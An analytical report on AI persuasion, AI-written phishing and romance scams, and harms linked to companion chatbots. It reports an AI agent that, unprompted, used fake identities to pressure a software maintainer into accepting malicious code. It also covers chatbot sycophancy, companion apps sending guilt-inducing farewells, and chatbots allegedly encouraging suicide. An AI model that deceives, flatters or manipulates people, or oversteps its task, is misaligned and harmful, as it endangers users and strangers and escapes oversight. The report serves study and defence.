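| Task | Read cards | Talked to AI that chose its own technique | Talked to AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Invest the extra money | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Pay for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

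Only the differences between the cards and the AI in the finance task were statistically significant. Telling the model to manipulate people did not significantly change how much money they committed in any task.

The rise of eight to ten points in the share of people willing to gamble is less alarming than it looks, because the gamble was probably a good bet for most participants. In Britain and America, the stake would double if the funds rose by more than 5%, halve if they fell by more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. An investor stood to gain £1 or lose 50p, so anyone who thought a big rise was more than half as likely as a big fall would expect to profit. The model had also argued about which fund to choose, and the extra investment may only show that people felt surer of their choice after discussing it.

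The supplement task is a better test of self-interest, because participants had to give up money for a product of doubtful value. The AI did hardly better than the cards in this task. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other tasks, and Akbulut and colleagues think its safeguards on health topics may be the reason. A model without those safeguards might sell more supplements. The cards may also have been unusually convincing, because they consisted of supposed reviews by other users.

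The policy task allows a rough check of whether persuasion weakens as acts demand more of people, using the condition in which the AI chose its own technique. Among people who began on the other side of the issue, 46% switched sides after talking to the AI, compared with 31% after reading the cards. For signing a petition, the figures were 39% and 34%, and for donating they were 15% and 12%. The gap shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 5 and then to between 2 and 3. But few people in the card group donated, and the proportional increase in donors was at least as large as the increase in signers. The donation gap may also be due to chance. The figures are consistent with the idea that people are harder to persuade when an act demands more of them, but they aren't good evidence for it.

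### Harmful choices

None of these acts was clearly bad for the person who did it. In a smaller randomised trial with 233 participants, researchers did try to steer people towards harmful options, and their manipulative assistant shifted choices in that direction. The decisions concerned money and emotional problems, where the assistant could exploit weaknesses such as low self-esteem. But all the situations were hypothetical, so nobody had to live with the option they chose. Someone who says he would follow an assistant's bad advice about a quarrel with his sister may not do so in a real one.

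In another experiment, quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into right or wrong ones. It was more persuasive than human persuaders who had a financial incentive, and it changed how much the quiz takers earned. A person who accepts a wrong answer in such a quiz loses a tiny amount of real money because of a message.

Someone who gives the wrong answer because he thinks it will pay isn't making a sacrifice. A message that gets him to give up £500 knowingly has to overcome his wish to keep the money, while one that hides the loss can use that wish. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "against their own self-interest" covers both cases, but the two need different evidence. Almost all the experiments with real money test whether people will give it up knowingly.

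### The acts ranked by cost

The next table lists the acts roughly in order of how much a person could lose by doing them. Unless otherwise noted, the comparison group had a conversation about an unrelated topic.

| Act | Most the person could lose | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a different opinion | Nothing | Average shift of about 14 points out of 100 |
| Choosing a harmful option in an imagined situation | Nothing | More harmful choices than with a neutral assistant that discussed the same decisions |
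| Signing a petition | A minute or two, and some unwanted emails | 13 to 20 more signers per 100 people |
| Clicking on a screen for charity | A few minutes of boredom | About 2 more clicks out of a possible 100 |
| Investing an extra £1 | 50p | 8 to 10 more investors per 100 people than with cards |
| Giving from a £1 bonus | £1 | 21p more per person |
| Giving up part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group | £3 | 2 to 3 more donors per 100 people than with cards, possibly by chance |
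| Giving from a bonus of up to £4 | £4 | 8p more per person |
| Giving up a month's wages | A month's wages | No experiment |
| Handing over savings, losing a job or committing a serious crime | Years of income, or liberty | No experiment |

A ranking of acts by how much people stand to lose depends on where they live. Signing a petition carries little risk in Britain, but under some governments a person could lose his job or his freedom for it. The ranking also leaves out conscience, since lying to a friend might cost no money and still be harder than giving up £4.

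The experiments put at most £4 at stake, or £20 if the older charity test counts. A month's wages in Britain is several hundred times as much as the larger bonuses in these experiments. No trend in the table is steady enough to extrapolate to sums that large, and there are reasons to think people behave differently when more money is at stake. Someone deciding about £1 has no reason to call his wife or wait a day. He may also find it awkward to refuse a children's charity after a pleasant conversation, and 21p is a cheap way to avoid that. With £10,000 at stake, most people would check first, and they would put up with a good deal of awkwardness.

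On the other hand, a swindler rarely has to get £10,000 in one step. They can ask for £20, then £200, and each payment makes it more embarrassing for the victim to admit that the previous one was a mistake. Asking for growing commitments worked in the petition experiment, which is a small hint that this might work for a chatbot. But those commitments all came within a single conversation and led to a signature. The AI in these experiments never returned day after day with a larger request, which would test the danger much better than a single appeal for £1.

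### How much of the objection survives

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the tests still mostly holds. Experiments have now shown that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say. Thousands of people have talked to a chatbot and then signed real petitions or given away real money. But the sums were smaller than the one Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed, the researchers provided the money, and the causes were ones that a sensible person might support. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe their £1 donation as low-stakes, and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or recurring donations.

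Nobody has tested their prediction. Testing it would take an experiment in which AI and trained humans both tried to get people to do something plainly bad for themselves. Their reason for the prediction is that skilled people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. The results so far weaken that reason, because Claude raised more than three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers, and chatbots beat champion debaters at changing opinions.

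A defender of the prediction could reply that the canvassers lost because Claude wrote faster and at greater length. In the experiments on opinions, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared once it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. The researchers didn't test a slowed-down Claude in the donation experiment. For good reasons, they also stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text, but Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of people who might have simple automated tools. Canvassers might have done better if they could have pasted in ready-made paragraphs.

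This defence saves the prediction but makes it less reassuring. Anyone using AI to persuade people would not slow it down to be fair. Humans' limited speed and patience may matter little in an argument about intelligence, but the target of a scheme would still face an AI that is fast and patient.

A better reason to expect the prediction to hold is that the target's resistance may set the limit, whoever is persuading. If hardly anyone will give up their savings after a ten-minute chat with a stranger, a brilliant persuader and an average one will both fail, and AI will have no room to do better than humans. This is plausible for a single short conversation, but less so for a relationship that lasts months or a target who doesn't realise what they stand to lose.

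So the objection shows only that the experiments haven't established whether AI messages can make people act against their interests. People may still be vulnerable, since the experiments didn't test this.

### Why experiments cannot go much further

The gap in the evidence is partly deliberate. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment on people is indefensible. They cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethical principles for research, which include respecting participants' own decisions and protecting them from harm. To test whether a chatbot could talk people out of their savings, a researcher would have to let some of them lose the money or come close to losing it. Even a trial that stopped the transfer at the last moment would leave people knowing they had been fooled.

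The precautions also affect the results. Researchers usually supply the money, so the worst outcome for a participant is a smaller bonus. They explain the deception afterwards. In the trial with 233 people, they also screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was right, but a manipulator would look for those people, so the trial may understate what a manipulator could achieve. Other features probably lead to overestimates. Participants in a university or company study have reason to trust that nothing terrible will happen to them, and may go along with suggestions they would reject at home.

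In a simulation, Akbulut and colleagues avoided the ethical problem by having a language model play the participant, which let them make the persuading model more aggressive than would be acceptable with real people. When told to manipulate, the persuading model used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real ones. The simulation shows what a model will write but not what a person would do in response, because a simulated participant has no money and no family to ask for advice.

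Researchers could still test much more demanding acts by choosing ones that are good for the person. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest vaccination and dieting as harder tests than signing a petition. Someone who keeps to a diet for six months because of a chatbot has given up far more than £1, and an ethics committee might well approve the attempt. If chatbots could not get people to do even that, it would be good evidence that messages are a weak way to get people to make sacrifices. Success would show that people will make a real sacrifice because of a message, but not that they will do something that harms them. Evidence of that has to come from outside the laboratory, above all from fraud, where people lose their own money and nobody gives it back at the end.

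## Deceiving people about what they are doing

Very few fraud victims knowingly give their money to a criminal. When a man moves his savings because a caller says thieves have got into his account, he thinks he is protecting his money. His wish to keep it helps the caller, since a man who cared less might not bother to move it.

Deception avoids the hardest step in the case for control because the deceiver only has to misdescribe the act, for example by making a payment to a thief look like a payment to a supplier. The false belief is also usually about something mundane, such as whether a particular invoice is genuine, and hardly anyone has a strong prior view about that.

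Deception can also turn the victim into an unwitting agent, who carries out part of someone else's plan without knowing what the act is for. The victim may lose nothing while a third person gets hurt.

### The parts of a false story

In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud on a company later identified as Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into clicking a link, revealing a password or making a payment, but became less suspicious after a video call that appeared to include the finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million,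 and learned of the fraud only after contacting head office.

Making payments that the finance chief orders is an ordinary part of the employee's job, so the fraudsters did not have to persuade the employee to steal from the firm. They needed a plausible identity, a false account of the situation and a request that made sense within that account. The supposed secrecy of the deal explained why the request was unusual and gave the employee a reason not to mention it to anyone.

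Any of these parts can fail. The identity fails if the target reaches the real person, or if the imitation can't keep up a conversation. According to the police, the figures on the Arup call mostly gave orders, so an unexpected question might have exposed them. The account of the situation fails if it contradicts something the target knows. The request fails if the supposed sender would never ask for it, or would ask differently.

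In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written using details of their jobs, and collected their explanations of what gave the false stories away. One participant rejected a message about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Another would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking a link. Of 161 comments about what an email asked for, 123 counted against the email, as did 58 of the 62 comments about the channel it came through. Participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do with them, so the study can't show how many people would fall for such an email at work.

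Accurate detail helped the deception. When the model was given only a person's workplace, participants said they would open the link in its message 32% of the time. This rose to 43% when the model was also given their name, job title and duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. More detail also creates more chances for error, and participants treated mistakes about their work as a warning.

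### Phishing real inboxes

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. For the automated attack, a program searched the web for each person's email address, and language models summarised the results and wrote an email based on them. About 10.0% of people who received these emails clicked the link, compared with 3.9% for generic emails. Personalising each email cost about three cents.

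Emails that the researchers personalised by hand did far better, at 24.2%, whereas in the persuasion experiments AI beat the experts. The researchers had limited the attacker to freely available models running on its own computers, so they did not test the best AI on the market. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from a research institute behind the study, adds that recipients had received security training and knew beforehand that they were taking part in a study. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a smaller experiment with 101 participants, found that AI and human experts each got 54% of people to click, against 12% in the control group. The two experiments differ too much to say which better reflects a real attack.

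Czybik and colleagues also found that people with a low to medium amount of information about them online clicked most. Perhaps the best-documented people clicked less because long profiles gave the models more chances to pick the wrong detail, or because people with a large public presence get more odd emails and trust them less.

These click rates measure how many people take the first step of a deception, which is bound to be more than the number who take the last. Someone who opens a link can still refuse to type in a password, and someone who types in a password has not yet sent any money.

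### A week with a false friend

Other frauds take much longer. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks or months texting someone, posing as a friend or possible partner, and then steer them towards a fake investment platform. Victims believe they are investing on the advice of someone who cares about them.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human operators in a simulation of the friendship stage. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a person, and the other was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the researchers had instructed to deny being an AI. The program added small typing errors, waited before replying, went offline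 at night and sent a message if the participant had been silent for a long time. Both partners kept the conversation platonic, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner on the researchers' combined scale, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). The AI scored higher on emotional trust and felt connection, but its lead on reliability was not statistically significant. Participants sent the AI most of their messages, and 46% installed its app, compared with 18% for the human partner.

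Only 22 participants completed the study, so 46% is ten people and 18% is four. Another ten dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have had more use for the tool.

The AI's human rivals were recruits from the lead researcher's university with six hours' training, who chatted to participants as part of their normal working duties. Press coverage in August 2026 made them sound more formidable. Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, described the AI's rival as a human scammer. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, also treats the result as direct evidence that AI outperforms human operators. Gressel and colleagues are more careful, saying that real scammers have months of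 practice and that many have a desperate motive to succeed because they are trafficking victims working under threat.

The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, which is mostly scripted texting that a chatbot could take over. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT every day, typically to translate, polish or draft replies. But no interviewee described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI, and the gangs gave the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, to their most skilled people.

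Installing a free app is far from that final stage, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how much money an AI could get out of someone. It is good evidence that an AI can pass as a human friend for a week.

### What the official figures count

The best official source on losses is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. In 2025 it counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time, and according to PPC Land it received 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, fake emails from bosses or suppliers for $30 million, and romance scams for $19 million. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists some of the uses of AI that the FBI described, including fake social media profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents, all of which help scammers establish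 a false identity, the first part of the story.

The FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI. The count therefore leaves out victims who never realised they had been talking to a chatbot and those who were too embarrassed to report anything. The FBI itself thinks many victims don't know how far AI was involved. Some people may also blame AI for a fraud that a human ran unaided, which would make the count too high. Most importantly, the count doesn't show how much of the money the criminals would have got without AI.

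The larger totals matter more for whether messages can make people act against their interests. Americans reported losing over $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, with or without AI. The experiments never put more than a few pounds at stake, whereas 18,589 people who filed complaints involving cryptocurrency each reported losing more than $100,000. People hand over their savings because of messages, and they did so before chatbots existed. The figures don't show how many others received the same messages and ignored them.

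### How far deception can go without AI

People who are deceived about what they are doing can be persuaded to do far more than hand over money, as happened in two older cases that did not involve AI.

For at least ten years up to 2004, someone telephoned US restaurants and shops, pretended to be a police officer and told managers to strip-search an employee or customer. People reported more than 70 such calls in about 30 states. In the best-known case, at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004, an assistant manager held an 18-year-old employee in an office for hours and took away her clothes. The assistant manager's fiancé then sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions. The hoax ended when a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then rang her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and found that the boss had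 been asleep.

The caller had only a voice on a telephone, which an AI system could now supply. The calls show that some people will obey such an order for hours, but they can't show how often one works, because nobody counted the managers who hung up.

The other case is the murder of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in February 2017. Two women smeared VX, a nerve agent, on his face, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they had thought it was a prank for a hidden-camera television show. By their account, men posing as producers had paid them to play similar tricks on strangers beforehand. If that is true, they had good reason to expect this one to be harmless too.

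The story about the prank may not be true. Malaysian prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing. In 2019 they dropped the murder charge against one, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt, so no court made a final decision on whether to believe the story.

The two deceptions worked differently. In Kuala Lumpur, on the women's account, the lie concealed what the act was. In Kentucky, the assistant manager could see perfectly well that she was taking a frightened teenager's clothes. The lie was about who was asking and why, and it worked because she thought the police were entitled to ask. The first kind of lie could make a murderer of almost anyone, whatever their scruples, provided that the act can be made to look innocent. The second kind needs someone who will set their scruples aside for an authority. (How much blame either kind of agent deserves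 is a separate question.)

The Kuala Lumpur plot also needed more than messages. Someone had to obtain a nerve agent and get it onto the women's hands, and the supposed producers met them in person. An AI system might hire people by text to do some of this, but each extra person could become suspicious.

### An AI agent and a software maintainer

In all the experiments above, researchers told the AI to deceive people. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case in which nobody had told the AI to deceive anyone. AISI had given a cybersecurity puzzle to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who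 decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

This bears on whether AI systems would ever try to manipulate people for purposes of their own. AISI set the agent's final goal, but the agent itself decided to deceive a stranger. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and AISI attributes this agent's behaviour to its persistent search for a way to finish its task. This is a modest version of what Hinton predicts, in which deception is a useful step towards an assigned goal.

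The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. It is also unclear when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. AISI says it can't yet judge how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

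The deception failed. The maintainer had an advantage that the Arup employee lacked, because a reviewer can read code and see what it does, however many people vouch for it. A bank transfer to a criminal looks like any other, so the employee could check only the story behind it. AISI nevertheless warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### Checks, delays and other people

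The deceptions at Arup and in Kentucky ended when the person being deceived contacted someone who was not involved. This took little effort, but in both cases it came too late. If a company requires a second employee to confirm large payments using a phone number it already has, a deceiver must fool two people through two channels.

The check must be independent of the message. Keith Custer, an FBI agent in Baltimore, told WMAR's *You're on a hit list* about emails warning his father of fraudulent charges on his credit card. The emails contained the card's last four digits and links to the card company's real website, and only the telephone number was false. Anyone who called it to check would have reached the swindlers. The Arup employee also had a check of sorts, since seeing a colleague's face on a video call used to be decent proof of who was speaking. AI has made checks inside the conversation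 less reliable, but a call to the finance chief's real number would still reach the real person.

Software can detect some deceptive messages. In the experiment with 101 participants, the researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort 381 emails, and it detected phishing with 97% accuracy and no false alarms. Messages that build a friendship are much harder to screen for. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial content filters. The filters raised few alerts, all of them false, because the messages were kind and contained nothing that looked like an offence.

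Delaying payments helps because the victim has to keep believing the false story until the money is out of reach. In 2025 the FBI and the banks tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers after someone had reported them, and froze 58% of it. A waiting period before large payments to new accounts would give victims more time to reconsider or mention the payment to a relative. It would not help when someone is deceived into an act that can't be reversed, such as putting poison on a man's face.

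Evidence that long deceptions are fragile is poor, even though every conversation is another chance to make a mistake. The AI in the romance-baiting study once forgot a participant's name and another time introduced itself again, and participants accepted ordinary human excuses. One participant asked outright whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know anything was wrong.

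Repeated contact with a deceiver doesn't seem to weaken his story much, at least among people who already trust him. Contact with anyone else is more likely to expose it. Calls from the FBI stopped one person from cashing in $750,000 of retirement savings and another from selling a house to send a scammer $500,000. Scammers appear to know this, and they move promising targets to private messaging apps early on. One lonely investor is easier to isolate than a large group of unwitting agents, who may have colleagues and families and could compare what they have been told.

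## Emotional attachment to chatbots

Scammers who pose as friends or lovers build attachment to get money. People can also become attached to a companion chatbot, which they use as a friend, partner or confidant, even when no one is trying to swindle them. If such a user then does something terrible, the company behind the chatbot may have wanted only subscribers, and the program may only have produced agreeable replies.

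### How attachment could lead to an act

Suppose a man falls out with his brother over their mother's house and starts telling a chatbot about it every night. The chatbot agrees that the brother sounds selfish. The man finds this comforting, so he confides more, and soon he consults the chatbot before answering his brother's messages. He sees less of his sister, who keeps telling him he is being unfair. When he decides to set fire to his brother's car, he tells only the chatbot, and it either encourages him or doesn't object.

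The chatbot takes the man's side because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is partly a by-product of training. Developers ask people which replies they prefer, build a model that predicts those preferences, and use its scores to train the chatbot. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so the training rewards agreement.

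Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the researchers had flagged as liable to distort users' beliefs or take decisions out of their hands. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI had wanted a chatbot that people liked, and it later said that giving users' thumbs-up ratings a bigger role in training had probably contributed to the flattery.

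Some companies appear to encourage reliance deliberately. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps answered about two in five with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. The researchers then tested such messages on American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as a neutral farewell, mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

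The fourteenfold increase is less striking than it sounds, because someone who gets a plain goodbye has hardly any reason to type anything else. The manipulative messages also made people more inclined to abandon the app. The experiments show that a chatbot can briefly delay someone's departure, but not that it can get them to do something as serious as burning a car.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent the previous three weeks confiding in Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika.

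Chail's case is the best documented of this kind, because he pleaded guilty and the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, sets out some of his conversations with the chatbot Sarai. On 5 December Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai.

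Replika can't have given Chail the idea of killing the Queen, although his case looks like a perfect example of attachment leading to violence. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Hilliard also found that the idea came before Chail's mental illness and was not a product of it.

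The chatbot may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. One psychiatrist thought he would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. The prosecution's psychiatrist, who disagreed with his colleagues about whether Chail was psychotic, also thought the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Hilliard accepted that by Christmas Day Chail had lost touch with reality and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. Chail had said that the prospect of joining Sarai after death was "quite a big motivating factor". Hilliard did not decide how much difference the chatbot had made.

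Sarai may also have helped save the Queen's life. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die after achieving his purpose, Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this reply in the castle grounds and gave himself up, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. Anyone using Sarai to direct an assassin would have been unlikely to let it send that message. Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and a further five years under supervision.

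### Deaths that led to lawsuits

Most of what the public knows about the other cases comes from families who are suing the companies.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the companies' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a court must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the facts in the ruling are Garcia's account, not findings.

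By that account, Sewell fell in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*, which asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's interest in him. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and left the school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app. His parents confiscated his phone, and five days later he found it and told the character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to come, and he died soon afterwards. Those last replies would make sense in a romantic story about a couple living apart, so if the allegations are right, the chatbot may have encouraged a suicide simply by continuing the story.

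The judge let much of the case go ahead. The companies had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, but she was "not prepared" to treat that output as speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. In January 2026, before any trial, the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

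Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. After his death, his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions.

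OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" of it. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that, according to the company, Adam told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. If so, he was isolated in an important way before the chatbot could have isolated him. The family's lawyer called OpenAI's response disturbing and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way the company programmed it to act. The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't check the company's account against them.

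The Raines' suit is one of 13 that a California judge coordinated in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Another concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". In a separate suit, which a court has allowed to continue, his family alleges that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The coordinated cases have moved slowly, and another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

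In all these cases, the chatbot allegedly approved of or failed to resist something the user had brought to it. A lawsuit filed by Jonathan Gavalas's father in March 2026 alleges that Google's Gemini played a more active role. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, started using Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, the family's lawyers say the exchanges came to resemble a romance within days. He died by suicide that October, and the lawyers allege that Gemini had presented death as a way for the two to be together.

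They also allege that Gemini sent him on real-world missions. In one, described in The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, Gemini allegedly told him that a humanoid robot would arrive by cargo flight at Miami airport, and that he should intercept the truck carrying it and destroy the truck and any witnesses. He drove more than 90 minutes to the spot with knives and tactical gear, but no truck appeared. At one point he asked whether this was a very realistic role-playing game, and Gemini allegedly dismissed the idea.

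Google says Gemini told Gavalas that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and return to the story in the next. If the family proves its allegations, a man set out to attack strangers because of a chatbot's messages and was stopped only because there was no truck. That would bring the case closer than any of the others to Harari's warning that AI could get people to pull the trigger. But such influence would still be very different from control, because the mission was a fantasy that served nobody's purpose.

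### How common the warning signs are

Individual cases can't show how many users are at risk, and the main figures come from two AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of the company's weekly users show signs of distress or attachment. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that users might be giving up their own judgement.

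| Sign | Share | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | ChatGPT's weekly users |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | ChatGPT's weekly users |
| Possible heightened attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | ChatGPT's weekly users |
| User in an extremely vulnerable state | About 0.3% | Claude conversations |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | Claude conversations |
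| Evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | Claude conversations |
| Evidence that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | Claude conversations |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users around then, so OpenAI's percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI warns that its detection method produces false positives and that some people appear in more than one category.

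These are counts of ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Any group of 800 million people will include many who are suicidal. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate, which covers a week, and many people would disclose different things to a survey than to a chatbot. But OpenAI's estimate is not evidence that suicidal planning is unusually common among its users.

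The Anthropic figures come closer to measuring influence. The researchers had a Claude model rate each conversation, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. They looked for signs such as regret to identify users who had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". The sample would contain about 270 such conversations (0.018%) and about 720 in which the user had adopted a distorted belief. The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. The figures also don't measure the share of people affected, since one user can have many conversations.

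Sharma and colleagues' other results fit parts of the proposed route. The chatbot distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with users, and less often by inventing information. For example, it told people who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Users usually introduced the belief themselves and built on each reply, so the belief grew during the conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to mislead users or take over their decisions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

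Among those conversations, evidence of actual harm to the user's judgement was more common where the user was more attached to the chatbot, and where the user treated it as an authority, in extreme cases calling it "Master" and asking permission for everyday decisions. This is some of the best evidence that attachment matters. But people whose judgement is already impaired may become the most attached, and the study can't rule this out.

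Among conversations where users left feedback, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the chatbot had changed or because different people were leaving feedback.

OpenAI reports that after it retrained its default model in October 2025, 97% of the model's replies in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance met the company's standards, up from 50%. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable. The increase still suggests that a developer can do a lot to improve how its chatbot treats users who are attached to it.

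### Whether the chatbots caused the harm

Some of the people in these cases were in serious trouble before the chatbot could have had much effect. Chail had planned a murder, and Adam Raine, if OpenAI is right, had been suicidal for years. Sewell Setzer's case is less clear, because his mother says his mental health declined after he began using the app, and the therapist's diagnosis came after that. A more recent plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, says ChatGPT worsened his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

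A chatbot may still be a cause of harm when the user was already ill, just as a missing light may be a cause of a fall down the stairs when the man who fell was drunk. But prior illness makes it much harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot, because people with these illnesses sometimes kill themselves or attack others without using one.

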